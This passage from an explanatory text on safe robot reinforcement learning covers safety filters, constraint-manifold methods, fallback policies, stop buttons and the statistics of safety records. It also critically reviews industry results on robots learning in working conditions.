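A barrier condition can also require more braking than the motors can supply. If the robot near the wall can decelerate at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 36 centimetres to stop from 0.6 metres per second, but it has only 30.

Reachability analysis takes this into account by working out which states still leave the robot a way to avoid every violation. For the wall, the condition is

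vΔt + v²/(2b) ≤ d

where d is the distance, b the strongest possible braking and Δt the time until the next decision. With b = 0.5 and ten decisions a second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. With b = 3, even the original command of 1.0 is safe, since the robot covers 10 centimetres before its next decision and 17 while braking. The barrier filter would have slowed it down unnecessarily.

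Some control problems can be described completely by two numbers, distance and speed. A seven-joint arm needs 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, and computing its exact safe set, the states from which it can stay safe, would take far too long. Engineers instead use simplified sets that exclude some safe states to make sure they exclude all the dangerous ones.

Predictive filters avoid computing the whole set. At each step, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, such as braking to a standstill. If it finds a plan that breaks no limit, the robot carries out the proposed action and the filter stores the plan. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next step of the plan stored earlier. The robot therefore always has a way to stop, as long as the model's errors stay within the margin the engineer allowed for. The drawback is the computation needed to solve a planning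 problem at every step (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

### Giving the policy only safe directions

A filter corrects an action after the policy has chosen it. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") instead changes how the policy's outputs are converted into movements, so that every possible output produces a safe movement. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) give the theory and test the method on a real arm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*.

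ATACOM starts with a limit of the form k(s) ≤ 0. For the wall, k(s) is minus the distance. It then adds a slack variable μ, the amount of room left, which turns the limit into an equation:

k(s) + μ = 0

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares the idea to a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to the surface. ATACOM lets the policy choose only among directions tangent to the constraint manifold.

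The program makes μ change more slowly as it approaches zero. The robot's distance from the wall must change with μ, so the robot has to approach the wall more slowly too. In a simplified version, the strongest push towards the wall might move the robot at 1 metre per second in open space, 0.51 metres per second when it is 30 centimetres from the wall, and 0.06 at 3 centimetres. The robot can still slide along the wall at full speed.

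This method requires a good model of the robot and a smooth formula for every limit. It also requires fast control, because a robot that follows a tangent for too long leaves the surface. An extra term pulls it back, but small errors remain. In a simulated game of air hockey at 50 steps a second, 0.1% of training episodes included a violation even though the model was accurate. When the model overestimated the arm's top speed, violations became more common, because the arm could not carry out the commands meant to keep it safe.

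ATACOM also considers only the present step. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator at every step but is still trapped by the group. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that could move 50% faster than the robot. It succeeded in 87% of trials when it knew the obstacles' exact speeds and in 58% when it estimated them from noisy positions.

The air hockey experiment on the real arm is one of the few in which a robot kept learning on hardware under strict limits. A policy that scored with 87% of its shots in simulation scored with 12% on the real table. Liu and colleagues first ran the policy unchanged for 100 episodes and retrained only the critic on the results, because training with the simulator's critic would have ruined the policy. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back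 after each shot.

After 500 episodes, the arm played worse than at the start. By the end of training, it scored with 71% of its shots, compared with 30% for a conventional planner that hit the puck harder. The limits kept the arm within its range of movement and away from the table's edges, so even the bad policies in the first 500 episodes did no damage. In the regular tests, the largest violation of these limits stayed close to zero.

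### Whether filters slow learning

A filter can slow learning by blocking actions the robot would have learned from, or speed it up by removing actions that are both dangerous and useless. There is experimental evidence for both effects.

ATACOM itself slows early learning, according to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It shrinks movements away from a limit as much as movements towards it. In the simplified wall example, a robot 3 centimetres from the wall could retreat at only 0.06 metres per second, so it would waste much of its practice there. Magliano and colleagues changed the method to shrink only movements towards a limit.

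In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 training runs for each setting, the new version learned faster than the original in all the tasks and usually performed better at the end. It had somewhat more violations in the first stage of training, because the robot moved more freely, but a similar number or fewer later. This is good evidence that the original slowdown came from a flaw in the filter's design and not from the safety limits themselves.

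In the same experiments, filtering helped the robot learn. Ordinary soft actor-critic could not learn the air hockey task with the seven-joint arm, but both versions of ATACOM did. Most random movements of such an arm do not come close to producing a good shot, and the limits removed many of them. The joint limits on Smith and colleagues' walking robot had a similar effect.

On some other tasks, unrestricted learning earned more reward because the best policy broke the limits. No filter can recover that extra reward, since the owner has ruled out the behaviour that earns it.

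A filter that silently corrects all unsafe commands can also keep the policy from learning to avoid them. Yang and colleagues combine a barrier filter with a reward for commands that need no correction. They report that this combination speeds up learning. They use the filter only during training in simulation, and their Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot, but it can then no longer correct unsafe commands in situations that the simulator left out.

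### Switching to a known safe policy

Some harms are easier to limit as a total over a trial than at each step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets a robot explore until this total might exceed a set limit, then gives control to a policy already known to be safe. That policy may come from a simulator or recorded data, and it can be slow or clumsy as long as it is cautious.

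At each step t, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast:

Φ = cost so far + γᵗQ_c(s, a)

Q_c estimates the cost of taking action a and then following the safe policy. It includes a penalty wherever the robot's learned model is uncertain. If Φ is below the budget, the robot takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the safe policy's action.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a car has a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far. The policy proposes to cut close to a tyre. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and its uncertainty adds 2, so the total is 9 and the car goes ahead. At the next step, the cost so far is 5 and the forecast for staying on this line is 6, which makes 11, so the safe policy takes over. This is still in time, because the earlier action was allowed only if the safe policy could finish the trial within the budget afterwards.

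After each trial, the program updates its world model and trains the exploring policy inside it. It ends an imagined rollout where the safe policy would have taken over, and sets the final reward to a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 3 and another safe route would earn 8, the exploring policy learns to take the other route. The program therefore needs no separate safety penalty, unlike Lagrangian methods. When Wendl and colleagues left out these early endings in simulation, the exploring policy kept relying on the safe policy and failed to reach the best safe performance.

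The program also gives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As with SafeOpt, the robot may need data from unrewarding places to show that a better route is safe.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the expected cost of every trial during learning stays within the budget. In addition, the average reward lost compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof makes several assumptions:

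- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The world's response to actions is smooth, with known limits on how fast it can change and how complex it can be.
- The true response always lies within the model's margins of error.
- The safe policy meets the budget in every world that the robot considers possible at the start.

Every method of safe exploration needs some form of prior knowledge, and here that knowledge is the last assumption. The guarantee limits only an expected cost, so collisions can still happen.

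The penalty in the proof can be very large. For a robot with seven state variables, γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1, random disturbances of size 0.1 and error margins two standard deviations wide, each unit of uncertainty adds about 7,200 to the forecast. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step would add 72, and the safe policy would almost never give up control. The working version measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of a group of neural networks differ, and it makes the size of the penalty a tunable setting. It stayed within budget on five simulated tasks, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the tuned version.

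Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted less than a crash. The safe policy came from a simulator, and all further learning happened on the real car. Averaged over five random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the safe policy, and the car met the cost constraint throughout learning.

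The choice of fallback affects how fast a robot learns. In a simulated navigation task, another method that braked in dangerous situations met the safety limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A robot that brakes stays safe but learns little about the route ahead, while one whose fallback policy keeps driving towards the goal continues to collect useful data.

### Checking a policy against many models

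SOOPER summarises everything the model does not know in one penalty. SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, draws many possible models of the world and requires a policy to be safe in all of them:

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every model f_m

J_c is the expected cost of policy π in that model, d is the budget and Δ is a safety margin. Suppose the budget is 15 and five models predict costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18. The average is only 8, but SBSRL rejects the policy because its cost would exceed the budget in one plausible model.

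The safety argument is that, with enough sampled models, at least one is probably close to the real world, and Δ covers the remaining difference. The number required can be very large. For a robot with seven state variables, the formula gives about 3,300 models under favourable assumptions, and 3.6 million if a quantity describing the complexity of the robot's dynamics is twice as large.

SBSRL also explores differently, requiring each trial to pass through enough uncertain situations but otherwise letting the policy pursue reward. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the robot follows it. Exploration stops once no safe policy would be informative enough.

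Vignola and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of race car, starting with 25,000 steps recorded from a safe policy. In three training runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost budget. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs. The budget was large enough to permit minor contact with the tyres, so "safe" here means the car avoided hard collisions.

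The hardware version used five neural networks, and Vignola and colleagues state that their proofs, which concern Gaussian processes, do not apply to it. The comparison with the average is still useful evidence because the two versions started with the same data and differed only in how they treated disagreement between models.

### A person with a stop button

A person watching the robot can prevent harm that nobody thought to include in the cost function, such as an arm dragging a cable off the bench. However, people react slowly. If the operator takes half a second to press the button, a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 30 centimetres first, the whole distance to the wall in the earlier example. People also tire, and few could stay alert through 24 hours of air hockey.

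An emergency stop is not always safe. An arm can hold its position with brakes, but a humanoid that loses power in the middle of a step falls over. For a humanoid, the emergency stop button needs to start a controlled stop, which again requires finding a safe fallback policy.

A stop can also provide training data. The program could store the seconds before the stop as examples of danger and train a safety critic on them, as Recovery RL does with staged violations. The robot would then depend less on a person reacting in time when it next came close to the same mistake.

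### How much a clean record proves

Mulkana and colleagues tested their handover robot with 12 people, five objects and two hand positions, running each combination three times for a total of 360 trials. The force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons in all of them. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.83%, or about one failure in 120 handovers. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than ten days of continuous testing at 30 seconds per trial. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

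The trials were not fully independent, because each person took part in 30 of them. Mulkana and colleagues found clear differences between participants, some of whom consistently experienced higher forces. An unusual hand or a habit of moving suddenly might cause failures only for certain people, and 12 people are a small sample. Training runs have the same problem, because one unlucky run may contain many bad episodes.

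| Test on hardware | Did the robot learn during the test? | Record | 95% upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues, by trial | No | 360 trials | 0.83% of trials |
| Mulkana and colleagues, by person | No | 12 people | 22% of people |
| Wendl and colleagues | Yes | 5 training runs | 45% of runs |
| Vignola and colleagues | Yes | 3 training runs | 63% of runs |

The limits for the race cars apply only if every run stayed within its budget. Three or five runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate, but the limits do not mean that failures are likely.

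Measured forces are more informative than a count of failures. In 95% of the handovers, the force stayed below 7 newtons, well under the limit of 50. This is more reassuring than if all 360 trials had reached 49 newtons. But ordinary handovers do not show what happens if a person suddenly pushes their hand towards the gripper, and the participants had been told to act cautiously. Some also moved their hands slightly to help the robot. In a separate set of 30 reaches, the robot came within a centimetre of its target only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues attribute part of this inaccuracy to the energy cap, which suppressed small corrections near the target.

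Learning makes a robot's safety record harder to interpret, because the policy that completed the first thousand trials is no longer the one in control. Evidence about a safety filter can still accumulate if the filter works independently of the policy. But a trial tests the filter only if the policy proposes something dangerous, so thirty thousand clean trials in which the filter never intervened would be little evidence that it works.

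Engineers can test a filter faster by giving the robot commands that should trigger it, such as driving at a foam wall. Muraccioli and colleagues similarly gave their humanoid aggressive speed commands. It kept going longer with the filter than without it before violating a limit and shutting down.

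## Robots that learn in homes, factories and large fleets

Most of the robots described so far practised for minutes or hours while researchers watched. A robot at work may repeat a task thousands of times a day, so it encounters rare failures, worn parts and changing conditions that would not appear in a few dozen laboratory trials. Companies have begun to publish results from robots that learn in or near working conditions, but they choose which tasks and measurements to report.

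### Which skills have reached the market

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades published work from level 0 (tested only in simulation) to level 5 (commercial products). Four-legged walking is among the most mature skills. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using RL in walking robots for jobs such as industrial inspection and delivery. RL for city driving, by contrast, had been tested only in simulation and tightly confined field tests as of 2024.

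Researchers typically train walking policies in simulation and put them on the robot without further training. The commercial success of walking robots is therefore good evidence for transfer from simulation, but little evidence about how well robots learn while working. The grades are also rough, because many papers describe only a single real-world trial. Simulation has worked less well for handling objects, the area where companies have turned to training on the robot itself.

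### Learning from good and bad attempts

In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence announced RECAP, a method for improving a VLA with the robot's own experience (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026, *π*0.6*). The VLA first imitates demonstrations of the new task. The robot then attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

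A second network, the value function, learns to rate the situations in the recordings. The critic in the plug example rates actions and learns from its own estimates for later steps, while the value function learns from how each attempt ended. Each step subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty. If the robot is on course to succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left.

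The program then calculates the advantage of each action by comparing two estimates made 50 steps apart:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(o′) − V(o)

where o is what the robot observes now and o′ is what it observes 50 steps later. The robot takes 50 steps a second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value function predicts 3,000 more steps as the arm reaches for a cup and 2,900 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because one second of work brought the end two seconds closer. If the arm fumbles and the prediction stays at 3,000, the advantage is −50.

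The program usually labels about 40% of the robot's own actions as positive and the rest as negative, but it always labels human corrections as positive. The VLA learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label added to its written instructions. When the robot goes back to work, the program always supplies the positive label, so the VLA produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with fast progress.

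This turns RL into a form of imitation, which suits large VLAs. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute exactly for this VLA because it generates movements by gradually refining random noise, a technique called flow matching. When trained on the same laundry data, the VLA completed far fewer folds per hour with a modified PPO than with RECAP. But RECAP has no deliberate way of exploring, so it relies on random variation in the VLA's movements and on human corrections for new behavior.

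The earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the amount of practice for each task. The last column compares the final policy with the same model after imitation alone, except for boxes, where it tracks the two rounds of practice.

| Task | Trials without corrections | Trials with corrections | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | Up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
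| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 | 720 | Fell after the first round, then doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers measured with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Failures on varied laundry and espresso fell by about half. These tasks take much longer than inserting a plug. If every box trial had used its full ten minutes, the 1,920 trials would have taken 320 robot-hours, or about 107 hours for each of the three robots.

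Some of the published figures conflict. Physical Intelligence states in its own summary, *π*0.6* (2025), that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. But if failures halved to below 10%, the robot was already succeeding more than 80% of the time before practice, so its success rate could not have doubled. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this entirely from its own attempts, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 trials with corrections for the same test.

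Reports of the longest demonstrations also leave out important numbers. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of continuous espresso making, and Physical Intelligence describes a day that ran from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., but neither account gives the number of failed drinks. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Even if all 59 boxes were perfect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 5%, or up to 50 bad boxes a day on a line that packs 1,000.

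The box task is the clearest example of a robot learning on the job, because the company collected the practice data where the robot would be used. The home test shows only that an already trained policy could work in a new place.

### Practising around the clock

Humanoid, a company that builds two-armed robots for factories and warehouses, runs its robots day and night and updates the policy while they practice. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes three tasks, and for each one the practice started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

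| Task | Practice | Completed per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings to a conveyor | 5 days | 291 to 412 rings | 60% to 67% of grasps |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | 4 days | 122 to 279 totes | 77.6% to 98.9% |

Humanoid chose PPO although on-policy methods usually need more data. In the company's simulated tests, PPO worked on every task with the same settings. The program adds random noise at one of the steps in which the VLA refines a movement, which provides the probabilities PPO needs and also makes the robot explore. Humanoid does not give the number of trials, but four full days of lifting totes would allow between 15,000 and 27,000, as the time per attempt fell from 23 seconds to 13.

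Much of the improvement came from speed. Engineers ran the policy 25% faster than the demonstrations, let it practise, and then raised the speed to 50% above the original. Each increase initially made the robot clumsier, because the arm started pulling away before the gripper had closed. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 and then recovered with practice.

The gains partly carried over to things the robot had not practised. After practising only with bottles, it handed over 40% more snack cans and 13% more soft bags per hour. On the ring task, it practised only picking rings out of the bin, but the whole job became faster.

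Long runs also showed that reward can rise because the robot's surroundings become easier, a problem that a short trial could easily miss. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75 although the robot had learned nothing useful. Humanoid had kept the original policy in control of about a tenth of the trials, and that policy's reward had risen just as much. Humanoid therefore measures all its gains against the original policy running at the same time.

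Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success and expects to get there with more robot time, because the learning curve on the real robot has so far followed a simulated curve that reached 100%. That match is weak evidence about the last percentage point. Failures become rarer as the robot improves, from 11 per 1,000 attempts at 98.9% success to one at 99.9%, so the robot needs more practice to encounter each one. The remaining failures may also have causes that are missing from the simulation.

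A working robot could at least test the claim quickly. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, and the tote robot could make that many attempts in 11 hours at its new speed.

### Ninety-six robots in one day

Robots can also get more practice by sharing one policy. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, did this with up to 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). They call the approach Collective Experience Learning. In the largest experiment, each robot had to pack a phone, a charger, a cable, a manual and a case into a box and close the lid, which takes two or three minutes.

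The policy learns without a critic, by imitating successful attempts by any of the robots, and the failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It finds the most similar passages in up to ten successful attempts and trains the policy on them more often. If a lid topples off one robot's box, for example, the policy practises what other robots did when they got the lid on from a similar position.

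Imitating successes can count as RL because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If J is the success rate, the change to the policy that raises it fastest is

∇J = J × E[∇ log π(actions) | success]

where π(actions) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in an attempt, and E averages over successful attempts. Making those actions more likely therefore improves the policy, as long as the attempts came from the current version. Stored attempts come partly from older versions, so the guarantee is only approximate. In a test with 16 robots, imitating all successes equally cut the success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%, while using failures to guide practice raised it to 86.7%.

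The researchers gave each robot the same amount of practice time and varied the fleet size. They published the number of trials for the 96-robot run. The other trial counts below are estimates based on the same average rate per robot.

| Robots | Trials | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 79.2% |
| 4 | about 410 | 50.8% |
| 8 | about 820 | 70.8% |
| 16 | about 1,600 | 86.7% |
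| 32 | about 3,300 | 92.5% |
| 64 | about 6,600 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 9,834 | 98.3% |

Each success rate comes from 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any training data. This is a stronger test than most laboratories run, and it shows that the policy works on other robots of the same model. The overall trend is clear, but the improvement in the last step, from six failures in 120 trials to two, could easily be luck. Small fleets made the policy worse, possibly because they produced too few successes to cover all the ways of failing.

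A fleet saves calendar time, which is

number of trials × time per trial / number of robots

For the largest run, this is 9,834 × 4.03 minutes / 96, or 6.9 hours. A single robot would need 660 hours for the same trials, or 96 working days of that length. Using a fleet shortened the run to a day but did not reduce the number of trials needed.

Working in parallel can increase the total number of trials, because robots that start together cannot learn from one another's mistakes until an attempt ends. On the 20-step combination lock, one learner that remembers dead ends needs 11 attempts on average. If 21 robots try the lock at once and share what they learn after each round, they open it in about four rounds, which is nearly three times as fast but takes about 86 attempts in total.

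The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more robots from that of more data, since larger fleets collected more data. Running eight robots for 12 days would produce about as many trials as running 96 robots for one day. If the large fleet still did better, the variety of robots and workstations would be the likely reason. That variety was considerable, with two of the 96 robots succeeding in most of their attempts and two others failing in most of theirs.

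The fleet was not especially efficient in number of trials. The researchers also trained one robot with an adapted version of RL Token, which reached 85.0% on the packing task after about 40 trials. The fleet of 16 reached 86.7% after roughly 1,600. However, a person controlled the single robot for about 40% of its data, while the fleet received no corrections at this stage, so the fleet saved expert labour but used far more robot time.

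It still required some expert labour. The data behind the human-guided stage included 978 successful packing attempts, with a person in control for 58% of the recorded time. At two to three minutes per attempt, people spent between 19 and 29 hours controlling the robots, not counting the original demonstrations. During the fleet run, people also had to mark every attempt as a success or failure and reset every workstation.

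*Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares its method with RECAP, which reached only 75.0% on the packing task. That result is weak evidence of how well RECAP can perform, because the researchers ran one round of it on about 1,400 recorded attempts. Physical Intelligence used two rounds for its boxes, and the fleet method had 9,834 attempts.

### Limiting harm during practice

All three groups mostly chose tasks in which a typical mistake is a dropped item or a spoiled box, but their other protections differ. Physical Intelligence had experts take over during some trials and retrained the policy between rounds of practice. That pause lets engineers test a new policy before it controls a robot, although the company says it retrained this way for convenience. In the fleet experiment, the policy changed while the robots were working, and operators watched for danger.

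Humanoid relies more on the robot. The robot's arms give way on contact, but this stops helping once a joint reaches the end of its range. A separate program therefore measures the force at the wrist and, if it passes a limit, stops the arm and plays its recent commands backwards to retreat. The trial then ends without a reward, so the policy also learns to avoid hard contact, and the stops became rarer during training. Humanoid designed this reflex to protect the hardware and does not report the forces on the people who took bottles from the robot. Mulkana and colleagues measured such forces in their own handover tests.

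Safety standards offer only partial guidance for machines that keep changing. ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools and surroundings. Engineers assess the risks of a particular use, and a policy that learns to move 50% faster may no longer match the use they assessed. The practical solution is to certify limits on force, speed and space that the policy cannot alter. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation addresses the problem more directly, requiring that the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" keep them within a defined task and space.

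### What companies leave out

The fleet researchers published unusually detailed records of breakdowns. In one day, 22 of the 96 robots had a total of 30 faults, mostly in computers and networks. Nine were hardware faults, including in joints, batteries and sensors, which is about one hardware fault for every 73 hours of robot time. The faults reduced the fleet's working time by only 1.3% because the other robots kept working. The records cover equipment failures but not collisions, damaged phones or near misses.

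Humanoid describes collisions and large forces as routine in its work but does not report how many parts broke. It also leaves out interventions on the ring task, saying none occurred during the final tests, so a customer cannot tell how often somebody had to step in during the five days of practice. Physical Intelligence counts the trials with corrections but not the hours experts spent watching. None of the three groups reports whether anyone was hurt.

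Even if nobody was hurt in the fleet's 660 robot-hours that day, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate would be one every 220 hours, or about nine a year for a robot that works 2,000 hours. To show that injuries happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the robots would need about 300,000 hours without one. That would take a single robot 150 years at 2,000 hours a year. The fleet of 96 could do it in about 450 working days, provided that somebody recorded every injury and the safety limits stayed the same while the policy changed.
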